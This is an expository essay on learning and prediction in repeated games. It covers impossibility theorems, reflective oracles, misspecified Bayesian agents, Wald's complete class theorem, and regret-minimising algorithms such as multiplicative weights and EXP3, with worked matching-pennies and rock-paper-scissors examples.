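If the changes to the payoffs are small enough, with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't settle close to equilibrium. Here, learning to predict means that the average squared difference between the predicted and actual probabilities goes to zero.

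Suppose two players care only about the current round, each is certain to show a particular side of their coin, and each predicts the other correctly. The player about to lose would rather switch, which would make the other's prediction wrong. So for both to predict correctly, at least one must be randomising, and the other must know it. But a rational player randomises only if both actions have exactly the same expected payoff.

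Suppose chance has raised the agent's payoff for matching on heads from 1 to 1.03 and left its other payoffs unchanged. Heads and tails are then equally good only if the agent thinks its opponent will show heads with probability 2/4.03, or about 0.4963. At 0.4964, the agent would show heads every time. The agent bases its prediction on the moves so far, and only finitely many sequences of moves are possible by any given round, so it can make only finitely many predictions in that round. If the payoff is drawn from a continuous range, the probability that it makes heads and tails equally good under one of those predictions is zero.

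Good prediction is harder to rule out when the players are patient, because they can follow elaborate plans and have more time to detect patterns. Foster and Young show that good predictions would still require both players to keep randomising for many rounds in a row, and that this also has probability zero.

This theorem holds however good the learning method is, but it relies heavily on exact maximisation. It doesn't cover a player who treats two actions as equal when their payoffs differ by a thousandth, and who can therefore toss a coin between them. Nachbar's theorem does cover responses that are close enough to the best. Foster and Young also note that an outside observer may see a regular pattern even when the players can't predict each other. For example, when both players in matching pennies respond to each other's past frequencies, their own long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium,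 even though neither is randomising.

### How a reflective oracle answers

In the diagonal argument, the adversary can find out exactly what the agent's rule predicts and then do the opposite. Reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, limit what a program can find out only in the cases that would otherwise lead to a contradiction.

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it may be unable to compute. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can toss coins and can consult the same oracle. With heads and tails as the possible outputs, Leike and colleagues' definition works as follows:

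1. The question consists of a program, an input and a number p between 0 and 1. It asks whether the program will output heads with a probability greater than p.
2. If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers yes. If it is less than p, the oracle answers no.
3. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer either way, and may choose its answer at random.
4. If the program sometimes runs forever, its probabilities of heads and tails add up to less than 1. The oracle may then answer as if the missing probability belonged to heads, to tails or partly to each.

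A program can use these answers to estimate a probability by repeatedly halving the range. Ten questions narrow the range to about a thousandth.

A program could ask the oracle whether the program will output heads with a probability greater than one half, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output tails, and if it always answered no, the program would always output heads, so both answers would be wrong. Answering yes 60% of the time fails too, because the program would then output heads 40% of the time and the correct answer would be a definite no. The oracle can only be correct by answering yes exactly half the time. The program then outputs heads with probability one half, and at that threshold the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

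Two players can also ask the oracle about each other. In matching pennies, the agent could ask whether the adversary is more likely to show heads than tails, then show heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. The adversary asks the same question about the agent and does the opposite. If the adversary were more likely to show heads, the agent would certainly show heads, so the adversary would certainly show tails. If the adversary were more likely to show tails, it would certainly show heads by the same reasoning. The oracle's answers are therefore consistent only if both players show heads with probability one half, which is the equilibrium. Neither player has to run the other's program, so they don't simulate each other endlessly.

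### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues fix one reflective oracle and consider every strategy that a program with access to it can follow. This class contains all computable strategies, because a program can ignore the oracle. Unlike earlier broad classes, it also contains the best responses to suitable priors over its own strategies.

Ties make it hard to calculate a best response in this class. An agent can use the oracle to predict each possible opponent, average the predictions and estimate the value of each action as accurately as it likes. But if two actions have exactly the same value, no estimate can confirm that they are equal, and an agent that waits to find out which is better could wait forever.

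Wyeth and colleagues solve this with another question to the oracle. If values lie between 0 and 1, the agent describes a program that outputs heads with probability

½ × [1 + (value of heads) − (value of tails)],

and asks whether this probability is greater than one half. If heads is worth 0.7 and tails 0.6, the probability is 0.55 and the oracle answers yes. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly one half and the oracle may give either answer, but either action is then a best response.

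The main result of the 2016 paper concerns players who know neither the game nor each other's strategies. A Bayesian agent can fail to learn good play because it may avoid trying an action that could do permanent damage. Leike and colleagues therefore used agents that explore by Thompson sampling. In any computable game, the probability that each of these agents plays within a given margin of a best response approaches 1 over time.

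The paper also suggested that the class would satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions for ordinary Bayesian players, but didn't prove it. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, write that the earlier work neither stated nor solved that problem fully correctly. They construct the missing strategy, which is in the class and can serve as a prior over all of it. For each strategy in the class, this prior gives every sequence of moves at least a fixed fraction of the probability that strategy gives it. Players who use this prior as their belief about each other have a grain of truth. In a known repeated game with computable payoffs, they learn to predict each other and approach an approximate equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues also remove an unnecessary requirement that all players know the others are Bayesian, and extend the proofs to games with more than two actions.

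In matching pennies, very impatient players of this kind end up showing heads and tails with nearly equal probability, because their predictions make the two actions equally good and the oracle breaks the tie.

Neither impossibility theorem applies. The class fails Nachbar's diversity condition because some of its randomising strategies have no non-randomising variant in the class. One such strategy goes through a list of all programs. In round t, it queries the oracle for the choice the t-th program would make, and makes the opposite choice. Every non-randomising strategy in the class is on the list, so each makes a choice in at least one round that the randomising one would never make.

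Foster and Young's argument fails because the payoffs come from a countable set of computable games, not a continuous range. The oracle also has some freedom in how it assigns the missing probability of programs that run forever. Wyeth and colleagues point out that this freedom lets the oracle shift the players' predictions enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

### Why this doesn't give a usable planner

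No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers exactly, but Leike and colleagues proved that at least one such oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converge on the right answer, with no way to tell how close each guess is.

For example, a program can guess whether another program will halt by answering "no", running the other program step by step, and changing its answer to "yes" if that program stops. It changes its answer at most once and is eventually right. But while the answer is "no", there is no way to tell whether it is final. By contrast, a program that calculates pi can stop once it has as many correct digits as it needs.

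When an agent that approximates a reflective oracle has to move, it can't tell whether its current prediction is almost correct or completely wrong, and the method gives no time by which the prediction will be good. The search for an oracle is also enormous. Leike and colleagues' procedure looks for tables of answers that are consistent with running the programs for a limited time. At stage ten, a table covers only ten questions, which may have nothing to do with the opponent, but each answer can take 1,025 values, so there are about 10³⁰ possible tables.

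The players must also share an oracle. Different reflective oracles can give different answers about the same programs, so a shared oracle amounts to an agreement, made before play, about how to resolve every circular prediction. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify. They suggest it might suit members of a common culture, or parts of a single mind. It suits an adversary much less well, since an adversary has no reason to adopt the agent's oracle. The construction proves that two agents can hold correct models of each other, but it gives an agent no way to ensure that its adversary meets the construction's assumptions.

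### Agents that predict themselves

The agents in these results model their opponents but treat their own choices as coming from outside the world they are modelling. Wyeth and colleagues also describe an agent that predicts its own future moves, using one model for itself and a separate one for its environment. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two models. Each hypothesis in their framework is a "universe", a single process that generates both the agent's actions and its observations, including the behaviour of other agents.

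An ordinary Bayesian agent learns about its opponent only from what it observes, but the "embedded agent" of Meulemans and colleagues also updates on its own actions, because two similar agents in similar situations are likely to act alike. It then chooses by evidential decision theory, like the agent that takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem.

The prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. Suppose an agent gives probability r to its opponent being a copy that will make the same choice, and otherwise expects the opponent to be equally likely to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, the agent expects 3r + 1.5(1 − r) from cooperating and r + 3(1 − r) from defecting, so cooperating is better if r is above about 0.43. A causal decision theorist would defect whatever r is, because its choice doesn't affect the copy's.

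This calculation works only if the agent gives a positive probability to every action it could take. If it were certain it would cooperate, it couldn't work out what to expect after defecting. Meulemans and colleagues call this requirement a "grain of uncertainty".

Embedded agents still need a grain of truth, and their hypotheses must now include universes that contain agents like themselves. Meulemans and colleagues meet this need by extending reflective oracles. As an alternative, they prove that there is a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the predictor itself. Both versions give more prior probability to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the program that describes one agent also describes the other. The agents therefore start out expecting others to resemble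 them.

With a grain of truth, embedded agents learn to predict each other correctly and approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, which isn't necessarily a Nash equilibrium. Each agent's strategy is close to a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it. This can allow cooperation where a Nash equilibrium doesn't. In a zero-sum game, the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. An agent can still use its own likely move as evidence about a similar adversary's move, but the adversary can do the same.

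## How a Bayesian agent fails against an adversary its model cannot represent

An agent's prior lacks a grain of truth when it assigns zero probability to the strategy its adversary is using. An agent with such a prior still updates by Bayes' theorem and plays best responses to its beliefs, but in matching pennies it can lose every round even though its beliefs never look unreasonable.

Suppose the agent and the adversary each show heads or tails, and the agent wins if they match. The agent assumes that the adversary's moves are independent flips of a coin with an unknown bias, and starts by treating every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After h heads and t tails, Bayes' theorem gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(h + t + 2) on the next move. The agent shows heads if this is at least one half, and tails otherwise. The adversary runs the same program on the same history to predict the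 agent's move and shows the opposite side, so the agent loses every round.

| Round | Agent's probability of heads | Agent shows | Adversary shows | Payoff the agent expects | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | heads | tails | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.333 | tails | heads | 0.333 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.500 | heads | tails | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.400 | tails | heads | 0.200 | −1 |
| 5 | 0.500 | heads | tails | 0 | −1 |
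| 6 | 0.429 | tails | heads | 0.143 | −1 |

Over 100 rounds, the agent's expected payoffs add up to about 1.9, but it loses 100. By then it is 95% sure that the coin's bias is between 0.40 and 0.60. Its posterior depends only on the numbers of heads and tails, so the perfect alternation has no effect on it. The losses have no effect either, because none of the agent's hypotheses connects the adversary's moves to its own. A fair coin produces 100 straight losses about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so an agent that also checked its model against its record would soon reject the model. Bayesian updating doesn't include such a check.

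An agent with a richer model can learn the alternation. One such agent keeps separate counts for moves that follow heads and moves that follow tails, with a uniform prior for each. Against an opponent that alternates out of habit, starting with tails, it loses only rounds 1 and 3.

But an adversary that runs the richer program and shows the opposite side still wins every round. Its moves are tails, tails, heads, and then a repeating pattern of two tails and two heads. In this pattern, heads and tails are each followed by heads as often as by tails, so the agent's estimates again stay near one half. A model that used the last two moves would predict this pattern, but an adversary running that model would produce a different one.

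Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* describes software experiments on this kind of arms race. Each side stores past sequences in a table, which grows when that side wins and shrinks when it loses. Over a broad range of settings, one side ended up with all the computing resources and kept them.

### Learning when every hypothesis is wrong

A model is misspecified if none of its hypotheses describes the process that produces the data. Bayesian updating still favours some of these hypotheses over others, and statisticians know which ones if the observations are independent draws from a fixed source.

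The relevant measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a source that produces each outcome o with probability p(o), and a hypothesis that gives it probability q(o), the divergence is

K = sum over o of [ p(o) × ln( p(o) / q(o) ) ].

A hypothesis's divergence, K, is zero if the hypothesis is correct, and larger the worse it predicts. Each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. Over n observations, the odds in favour of hypothesis 1 over hypothesis 2 therefore grow roughly like exp(n × [K₂ − K₁]), so the agent comes to favour the hypothesis with the smaller divergence.

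Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior becomes confined to a limited set of hypotheses, which may contain more than one. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution, at a rate that depends on how complex the model is and how much prior probability lies near those hypotheses.

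The hypothesis with the lowest KL divergence from the truth can still lead an agent to the wrong action. Suppose an opponent shows heads 60% of the time, and the agent, which wins by matching the opponent, considers only two hypotheses, 45% and 90%. Their KL divergences from the truth are 0.045 and 0.311. If the first 20 moves include 12 heads, the odds move from even to 204 to 1 in favour of 45%. The agent then shows tails every time and loses an average of 0.2 a round. If it believed the much less accurate 90% hypothesis, it would show heads and win an average of 0.2 a round. This happens because the agent's payoff depends only on whether its predicted probability of heads is above or below one half, while KL divergence measures how accurate the probabilities are.

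The posterior may also never settle. Suppose the agent thinks its opponent shows heads with probability either 0.8 or 0.2, as in the earlier two-type game, but the opponent is tossing a fair coin. Each heads multiplies the odds of the 0.8 type by four, and each tails divides them by four. Because the two hypotheses are equally wrong, the agent swings between them for as long as the game lasts. Whenever there have been three more heads than tails, it is 98% sure that it faces the 0.8 type and expects to win 0.58 a round, although its true expected payoff is 0.

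Misspecification isn't always harmful. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian who wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still learn the correct relationship between two quantities. But their theorems require data from a fixed source, and an adversary can change its behaviour in response to the agent.

### When the agent's choices affect the data

When an agent's actions affect its data, they also affect which hypothesis is least wrong. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) illustrates this with a monopolist who can charge a price of 2 or 10. On average, the monopolist sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high price, for revenues of 68 and 20. It believes that average sales are a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The correct values, a = 42 and b = 4, are outside these ranges.

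Whichever price the monopolist always charges, its sales imply that the other price would earn more. If it always charges 2, the only values that fit the sales are a = 40 and b = 3. These values predict sales of 10 units at the high price, for a revenue of 100, so the monopolist should raise the price. If it always charges 10, every pair of values that fits the sales implies that the low price would earn more.

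In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs give probability only to the hypotheses that best fit the data the players' strategies produce. In this example, the monopolist charges 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36. It believes that a = 40 and b = 10/3, so it expects to earn 66.7 at either price. Esponda and Pouzo proved that if players' behaviour settles down, it settles at such an equilibrium. But it may not settle, and the proof assumes that each player treats its environment as unchanging.

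Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, work out what happens when an agent chooses between two actions by Thompson sampling and considers two hypotheses, each recommending a different action. They find three possibilities:

- If each action produces data that support the hypothesis recommending it, the agent eventually settles on one of them. Chance determines which, and it may be the wrong one.
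- If one hypothesis fits better whichever action the agent takes, the agent settles on that hypothesis.
- If each action produces data that undermine the hypothesis recommending it, the agent's beliefs keep moving between the two forever.

In the last case, the agent takes the worse action in a fixed share of rounds, so its total loss grows in proportion to the length of the game. The same happens in the first case if the agent settles on a hypothesis under which the wrong action looks best.

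The agent in the table is caught in a similar loop. Whenever its estimate favours tails, it shows tails, the adversary shows heads, and the estimate moves back towards heads. The monopolist loses little because customers respond to the price without trying to reduce its revenue. But the adversary picks the most damaging response, so the agent loses as much as the game allows.

### Better priors and whole strategies

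A better prior helps a Bayesian agent against many opponents, such as the one that alternates out of habit. But whatever the agent's prior, Nachbar's diagonal argument applies to every prediction rule that the adversary can run, including one that averages the predictions of many models.

The agent could also add the hypothesis that the adversary is running the agent's program. This hypothesis is correct, but it doesn't help the agent choose between heads and tails, since either choice would lose.

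Randomising does help an agent that chooses between whole strategies instead of single moves. When a reader suggested choosing between strategies, Steinhardt replied that this was already standard. It makes no difference if the adversary responds only to moves it has seen, because the look-ahead equation already includes those responses. But if the adversary responds to the agent's program itself, every program that doesn't randomise loses every round, while one that tosses a coin breaks even on average, provided that the adversary can't predict the coin. An agent that compares programs will therefore choose one that tosses a coin.

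How well this works depends on the agent's probabilities. Suppose the agent believes that the adversary is running the agent's program with probability s, and otherwise shows heads 60% of the time out of habit. Showing heads has an expected payoff of 0.2(1 − s) − s, which is better than the coin's 0 only if s is below one sixth. If s is 0.1, the agent shows heads. If it loses, s rises to 0.22 by Bayes' theorem, and an agent that looks one round ahead switches to the coin. By then it has lost one round to an adversary that would have beaten the original agent every time.

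The Bayesian approach succeeds here, but only because the agent's hypotheses include the right one. An adversary that showed heads for 50 rounds before starting to exploit the agent would fit neither hypothesis, and after those 50 rounds the agent would be almost certain that its opponent was habitual.

Choosing between whole strategies can also take much more computation. In six rounds of matching pennies, a strategy that doesn't randomise needs a move for each of the 63 histories it might face, so there are 2⁶³, or about 9 quintillion, such strategies.

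### The dispute over random bits

Bayesian decision theory normally gives an agent no reason to toss a coin. If the agent thinks its opponent will show heads with probability 0.4, it expects −0.2 from heads, 0.2 from tails and 0 from a coin toss. The expected payoff of a random choice is a weighted average of the options' expected payoffs, so it can't exceed the best of them. If both sides have the same expected payoff, the agent is indifferent between tossing the coin and picking a side.

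Steinhardt accepts this argument in *The Power of Noise* (2014), and quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson making it for whole strategies. But the argument assumes that the probabilities of the adversary's moves stay the same whether or not the agent randomises. An adversary that runs the agent's program behaves differently if the program uses a coin flip that the adversary can't predict, which is why the agent in the previous example could strictly prefer to randomise.

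In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, questioned this way of treating random bits. The algorithm in the title, an early relative of multiplicative weights, combines yes-or-no predictions from several experts and gives less weight to those that have made mistakes. One version follows the weighted majority, and another picks a prediction at random in proportion to the weights. With 10 experts, the best of whom makes 20 mistakes, the standard proofs show that the first version makes at most 56 mistakes and the randomised version at most 32 on average.

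Yudkowsky argued that the randomised version's better limit on mistakes doesn't come from better predictions. Its proof fails if the adversary receives a copy of the random bits, so the comparison lets the adversary anticipate everything the agent does except what depends on those bits. He also pointed out that a smaller upper limit on mistakes doesn't imply fewer actual mistakes, and he expected the version without randomness to do better when no adversary is present. For example, if 70% of the cards in a shuffled deck are blue and 30% are red, always guessing blue is right 70% of the time, while randomly guessing blue 70% of the time and red 30% of the time is right only 58% of the time.

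He made an exception for opponents who are smarter than the agent and know its method. He agreed that an agent playing rock-paper-scissors against such an opponent is wise to choose at random, because this prevents the opponent from using its intelligence.

Steinhardt answered that private randomness is a realistic assumption. An agent can hide its random bits much more reliably than the rest of its reasoning. It can also produce them with a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret number into a long sequence. An adversary is unable to predict the sequence only if the number stays secret and the adversary's computing power is limited.

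In *The Power of Noise*, Steinhardt added that choosing moves at random can help even against an opponent that isn't a superintelligence. A person who starts losing at rock-paper-scissors to a slightly better player can stop losing on average by playing randomly.

Yudkowsky and Steinhardt disagree less about the mathematics than about when the assumption applies. Yudkowsky's objection is persuasive for shuffled cards and other environments that don't react to the agent's method. Steinhardt has the stronger case against a real adversary, because keeping a few bits secret is usually easier than reasoning in a way that nobody can anticipate. But Steinhardt goes too far in concluding that a fully Bayesian stance should be abandoned for problems like this one, since a Bayesian agent that expects its program to leak can choose to randomise for Bayesian reasons.

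### Wald's complete class theorem

Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s that, under suitable conditions, an agent loses nothing by considering only strategies that are optimal for some prior. Wald compared strategies by their risk, or expected loss, in each possible state of the world. One strategy dominates another if its risk is never higher and is lower in at least one state. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it, and a class of strategies is complete if every strategy outside it is dominated by one inside. A strategy is Bayes if it has the lowest average risk for some prior.

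If there are finitely many states, actions and possible observations, the Bayes strategies form a complete class. Duanmu and Roy (2016) explain in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* that every admissible strategy is then Bayes, and that every strategy that is Bayes for a prior giving positive probability to all states is admissible. If the prior gives some state zero probability, a Bayes strategy can be inadmissible because it may do needlessly badly in that state.

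The penalty kick shows why the theorem holds. We can plot each of the kicker's strategies as a point whose coordinates are its chance of missing if the goalkeeper dives left and its chance of missing if he dives right. Kicking left is the point (0.4, 0.2) and kicking right is (0.1, 0.3). By randomising between them, the kicker can reach any point on the line that joins them. An even split, at (0.25, 0.25), dominates a weak shot that misses 35% of the time whichever way the goalkeeper dives.

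The set of achievable points is convex, meaning it contains the line between any two of its points. At each admissible point, a straight line touches the edge of the set without cutting into it. *Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) explains how to read the slope of this line as a prior. In the penalty kick, the line gives a left dive probability 0.25 and a right dive 0.75. Under this prior, every mixture of left and right misses 25% of the time, so all of them are Bayes, while the weak shot misses 35% of the time and isn't Bayes for any prior.

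Polson and Zantedeschi give a less artificial example of domination. A forecaster predicts coin flips using raw frequencies and receives a penalty of −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. After three heads in a row, it gives tails a probability of 0, so its penalty is infinite if the next flip is tails. A Bayesian who starts the counts of heads and tails at one half each gives tails a probability of 0.125, and has a lower expected penalty whatever the coin's bias, unless the coin always lands the same way.

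With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions. In one of Wald's versions, the possible states must form a closed and bounded set, the losses and the probabilities of the data must change continuously with the state, the actions must meet a similar condition, and every prior must have a unique best strategy. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) explains that the proof uses compactness and continuity to approximate the problem by a finite zero-sum game.

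Without conditions like these, the theorem can fail. If an unknown quantity can be any real number and the measurements have normally distributed errors, the sample average is an admissible estimate under squared error, but it is only a limit of Bayes estimates with wider and wider priors, not the Bayes estimate for any single prior. Duanmu and Roy restore a version of the connection by allowing priors that contain infinitely small probabilities.

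### Minimax strategies and the least favourable prior

The theorem suggests that minimax strategies are also Bayes, and von Neumann's minimax theorem proves this directly for finite zero-sum games. Let x* be the agent's minimax strategy, y* the adversary's, and V the value of the game, and suppose the agent's prior over the adversary's moves is y*. No strategy has an expected payoff above V under this prior, because y* holds the agent to at most V. Since x* guarantees at least V, its expected payoff is exactly V, so it is optimal under this prior.

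Statisticians call y* the least favourable prior, because it gives the lowest expected payoff to an agent that knows it and plays a best response. In the penalty kick, y* gives a left dive a probability of 0.25, and a best response to any other prior would score more than 75% of the time.

Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014), in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret*, apply the idea to an agent that plans over many steps without knowing how its environment works. If the game between the agent and nature has a value, the plan with the best worst-case result is the Bayes-optimal plan for the worst prior nature could choose. They think it is feasible to compute such plans for small problems, but know of no useful method for large ones.

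The equivalence shows that playing minimax can be consistent with Bayesian decision theory. Refusing to predict the goalkeeper doesn't by itself make the minimax kicker irrational, since a Bayesian with the right prior could kick the same way. But a strategy can be optimal for the least favourable prior and still lack the minimax guarantee. Always kicking left is also optimal for that prior, yet it scores only 60% of the time if the goalkeeper always dives left. This can't happen when only one strategy is optimal for the least favourable prior, because that strategy must be the minimax one.

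In repeated matching pennies, a least favourable prior makes every sequence of the adversary's moves equally likely. An agent with this prior never learns, because it gives heads a probability of one half whatever it has seen. The agent in the table had a prior that let it learn, and the adversary used that learning to beat it.

The complete class theorem doesn't help choose between these agents. Every strategy in matching pennies has an average payoff of 0 over the 64 possible sequences of six moves, so a strategy that does better on some sequences must do worse on others. No strategy dominates another, and all are admissible and Bayes, including the one that loses every round to an adversary running its program.

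The theorem also does not account for the computation a strategy requires. Steinhardt, who counted the theorem among the justifications for Bayesian methods, noted that even if the best strategy overall is Bayesian, the best one an agent can compute efficiently may not be. The agent must also solve the game for the adversary before it can find the least favourable prior.

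## Guarantees that need no model of the adversary

An agent can get a guarantee against every adversary without solving the game first, and it can still learn from the adversary's moves. The guarantee limits the agent's regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action against the moves the adversary actually made. If ℓ(t, a) is the loss from action a in round t, then

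regret = agent's total loss − min over a of [ sum over t of ℓ(t, a) ].

Losses here range from 0 to 1, so in rock-paper-scissors a win counts as 0, a draw as 0.5 and a defeat as 1. The agent that estimated a coin's bias in matching pennies lost all 100 rounds to an adversary that alternated between tails and heads. Always showing heads would have lost 50 rounds, so the agent's regret was 50.

Regret is measured against the best single action because no agent can expect to match the best sequence of actions, which wins every round. Low regret is still useful. In any round of rock-paper-scissors, the payoffs of the three actions add up to zero, so over a whole game at least one action breaks even or better. An agent with low regret therefore comes close to breaking even against any adversary, and if the adversary favours paper, the agent does nearly as well as a player who always chose scissors.

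*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the idea to James Hannan and David Blackwell. In 1957, Hannan proved that an agent that knows the payoff table and sees the opponent's moves can make its average regret per round approach zero, whatever the opponent does. Blackwell's work on games with several payoffs at once led to the same result in a different way. In 1968, Alfredo Baños extended it to agents that see only their own payoffs.

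All these methods need randomness. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that an adversary can force a regret of at least half the number of rounds on any agent that doesn't randomise.

### The multiplicative weights algorithm

Multiplicative weights, the method Steinhardt recommended in 2012, takes only a few lines. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives it under the name Hedge:

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
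2. Choose an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. Find out what each action would have lost in this round.
4. Multiply each action's weight by exp(−η × its loss), and go back to step 2.

The learning rate η sets how strongly the agent reacts to each loss. A rate of about 1.39 is close to the best choice for a five-round game, and it makes the arithmetic easy because a draw then halves an action's weight and a defeat quarters it. Suppose the adversary plays paper, paper, rock, paper, then scissors.

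| Round | Probability of rock, paper, scissors | Adversary plays | Agent's expected loss | Total weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | paper | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.14, 0.29, 0.57 | paper | 0.29 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.05, 0.19, 0.76 | rock | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.06, 0.47, 0.47 | paper | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.02, 0.33, 0.65 | scissors | 0.65 | 0.16 |

The agent's expected losses add up to 2.52. The best single action, scissors, would have lost 1.5, so the expected regret is 1.02.

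### Why regret stays low

The total weight falls fastest in rounds where the agent's expected loss is highest, because heavily weighted actions do badly in those rounds. But the total can never fall below the weight of the best action, so the agent can't keep losing heavily unless every action does too.

To turn this into a bound, let N be the number of actions, T the number of rounds and m the agent's expected loss in a given round. Each round multiplies the total weight by the average of exp(−η × loss), weighted by the agent's probabilities. Because losses lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma implies that this average is at most exp(−ηm + η²/8). In the first round of the table, for example, the resulting upper bound on the total weight is 1.91, and the actual total is 1.75.

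The total weight starts at N. If M is the agent's expected loss over the whole game, then

final total weight ≤ N × exp(−ηM + η²T/8).

If B is the total loss of the best action, that action's weight ends at exp(−ηB), and the total is at least this large. Putting the two facts together and taking logarithms gives

M − B ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The left side is the expected regret. A low learning rate makes the first term on the right large, because the agent is slow to abandon bad actions. A high rate makes the second term large, because the agent overreacts to single rounds. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), which makes the terms equal and gives

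expected regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

Seldin (2025) sets this version of the proof as an exercise in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, after a simpler version whose bound is twice as large.

With three actions and 1,000 rounds, the learning rate is 0.094 and the regret is at most 23.4, or 0.023 a round. If a win pays +1 and a defeat −1, payoffs cover a range of 2 instead of 1, so the limit doubles to 46.9, or 0.047 a round. The limit is proportional to the range, whatever its size. *Learning and Collusion in Multi-unit Auctions* (2023), for example, uses a version for losses between 0 and a chosen maximum.

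An agent using this method therefore expects to lose at most 46.9 over 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against any adversary. Against the lopsided player from earlier, who plays paper 60% of the time, always choosing scissors earns 350 on average, so the agent expects to earn at least 303. A player who chooses uniformly at random expects to earn 0 against any adversary, including the lopsided player.

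The average regret falls slowly, since halving it takes four times as many rounds. No other method can do much better in general. If every loss is a fair coin flip, any agent's expected loss is T/2, but the best of many actions will have lost less by chance. Seldin notes that this gap approaches √(T ln N / 2) when there are many actions and many rounds, so no limit that holds in all cases can be lower than the algorithm's.

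To set a fixed learning rate, the agent also has to know the number of rounds. If it doesn't, it can lower the rate as the game goes on. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) proves a limit of √(T ln N) for this case, which is 33.1 in the three-action example.

### What the adversary may know

Sato and Ito (2025), in *Fast EXP3 Algorithms*, allow the adversary to know the agent's program and everything that has happened so far, but require it to fix the losses for a round before it learns which action the agent has drawn. The adversary can therefore work out the agent's exact probabilities for the round. In the table, for example, it could have known before round 3 that scissors had a probability of 0.76. If it could also see the draw first, it would win every round, as it does against an agent that doesn't randomise.

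The bound does not depend on the adversary's complexity because the proof uses only the losses. It holds for every sequence of losses between 0 and 1, whether they come from a coin, a person or a program that simulates the agent perfectly. An adversary that can calculate the agent's probabilities will choose the move that hurts the agent most, but that move also lowers the weights of the actions the agent relied on.

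This addresses much of Steinhardt's complaint about recursive modelling. In rock-paper-scissors, the agent needs three multiplications a round, while a four-layer recursive model involves thousands of decision problems. The agent's guarantee also covers adversaries that no such model contains. But regret compares the agent only with fixed actions, and the comparison holds the adversary's moves constant even if other actions would have changed them.

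### When the agent sees only its own result

Step 3 requires the agent to know what every action would have lost. In rock-paper-scissors, the adversary's move reveals this. A convoy that chooses between two roads may learn only whether there was an ambush on the road it took.

Computer scientists call this the adversarial bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines sees what the chosen machine pays but not what the others would have paid. In the adversarial version, someone hostile may set the payouts.

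The EXP3 algorithm, which Peter Auer and colleagues introduced, fills in the missing losses with estimates. If the agent chose an action with probability p and lost ℓ, the estimate is ℓ/p for that action and 0 for every other action. The agent then updates its weights as before, using the estimates in place of the real losses.

These estimates are badly wrong in any single round but correct on average. Suppose the agent chooses an action with probability 0.2, and the action would lose 0.5. The agent records a loss of 2.5 when it chooses the action and 0 when it doesn't, so the average estimate is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, the true loss.

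The agent doesn't need to explore deliberately, because whenever it chooses an action and loses something, that action's weight falls and the probabilities of the others rise. Seldin points out that this works only when the algorithm counts losses. In the version that counts rewards, a chosen action gains weight, so the agent could get stuck on it unless it sometimes tried the others deliberately.

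The noise in the estimates raises the limit on regret to √(2NT ln N). With three actions and 1,000 rounds, this is 81.2, compared with 23.4 when the agent sees every loss, an increase by a factor of 2√3. The 2 comes from the proof, which can't use Hoeffding's lemma because the lemma needs losses between 0 and 1, and an estimate such as 2.5 lies outside that range. The √3 comes from seeing only one loss in three. No algorithm can guarantee a regret that grows more slowly than √(NT), although some do slightly better than EXP3 by removing the logarithm.

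The limit of 81.2 is also only an average over the agent's random draws, and a single game can go much worse. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give a modified version of EXP3 whose limit holds with any chosen probability. At 95%, the limit is about 571 over 1,000 rounds, which is no use to an agent that could lose 500 on average by choosing uniformly at random. Over a million rounds, it is about 18,000, or 0.018 a round, so an agent with so little feedback needs a long game for the guarantee to be useful.

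Computation is less of an obstacle. Sato and Ito show that an agent can run EXP3 in constant expected time per round, however many actions it has. EXP3 changes only one weight in each round, and a suitable data structure lets the agent draw an action without going through all of them.

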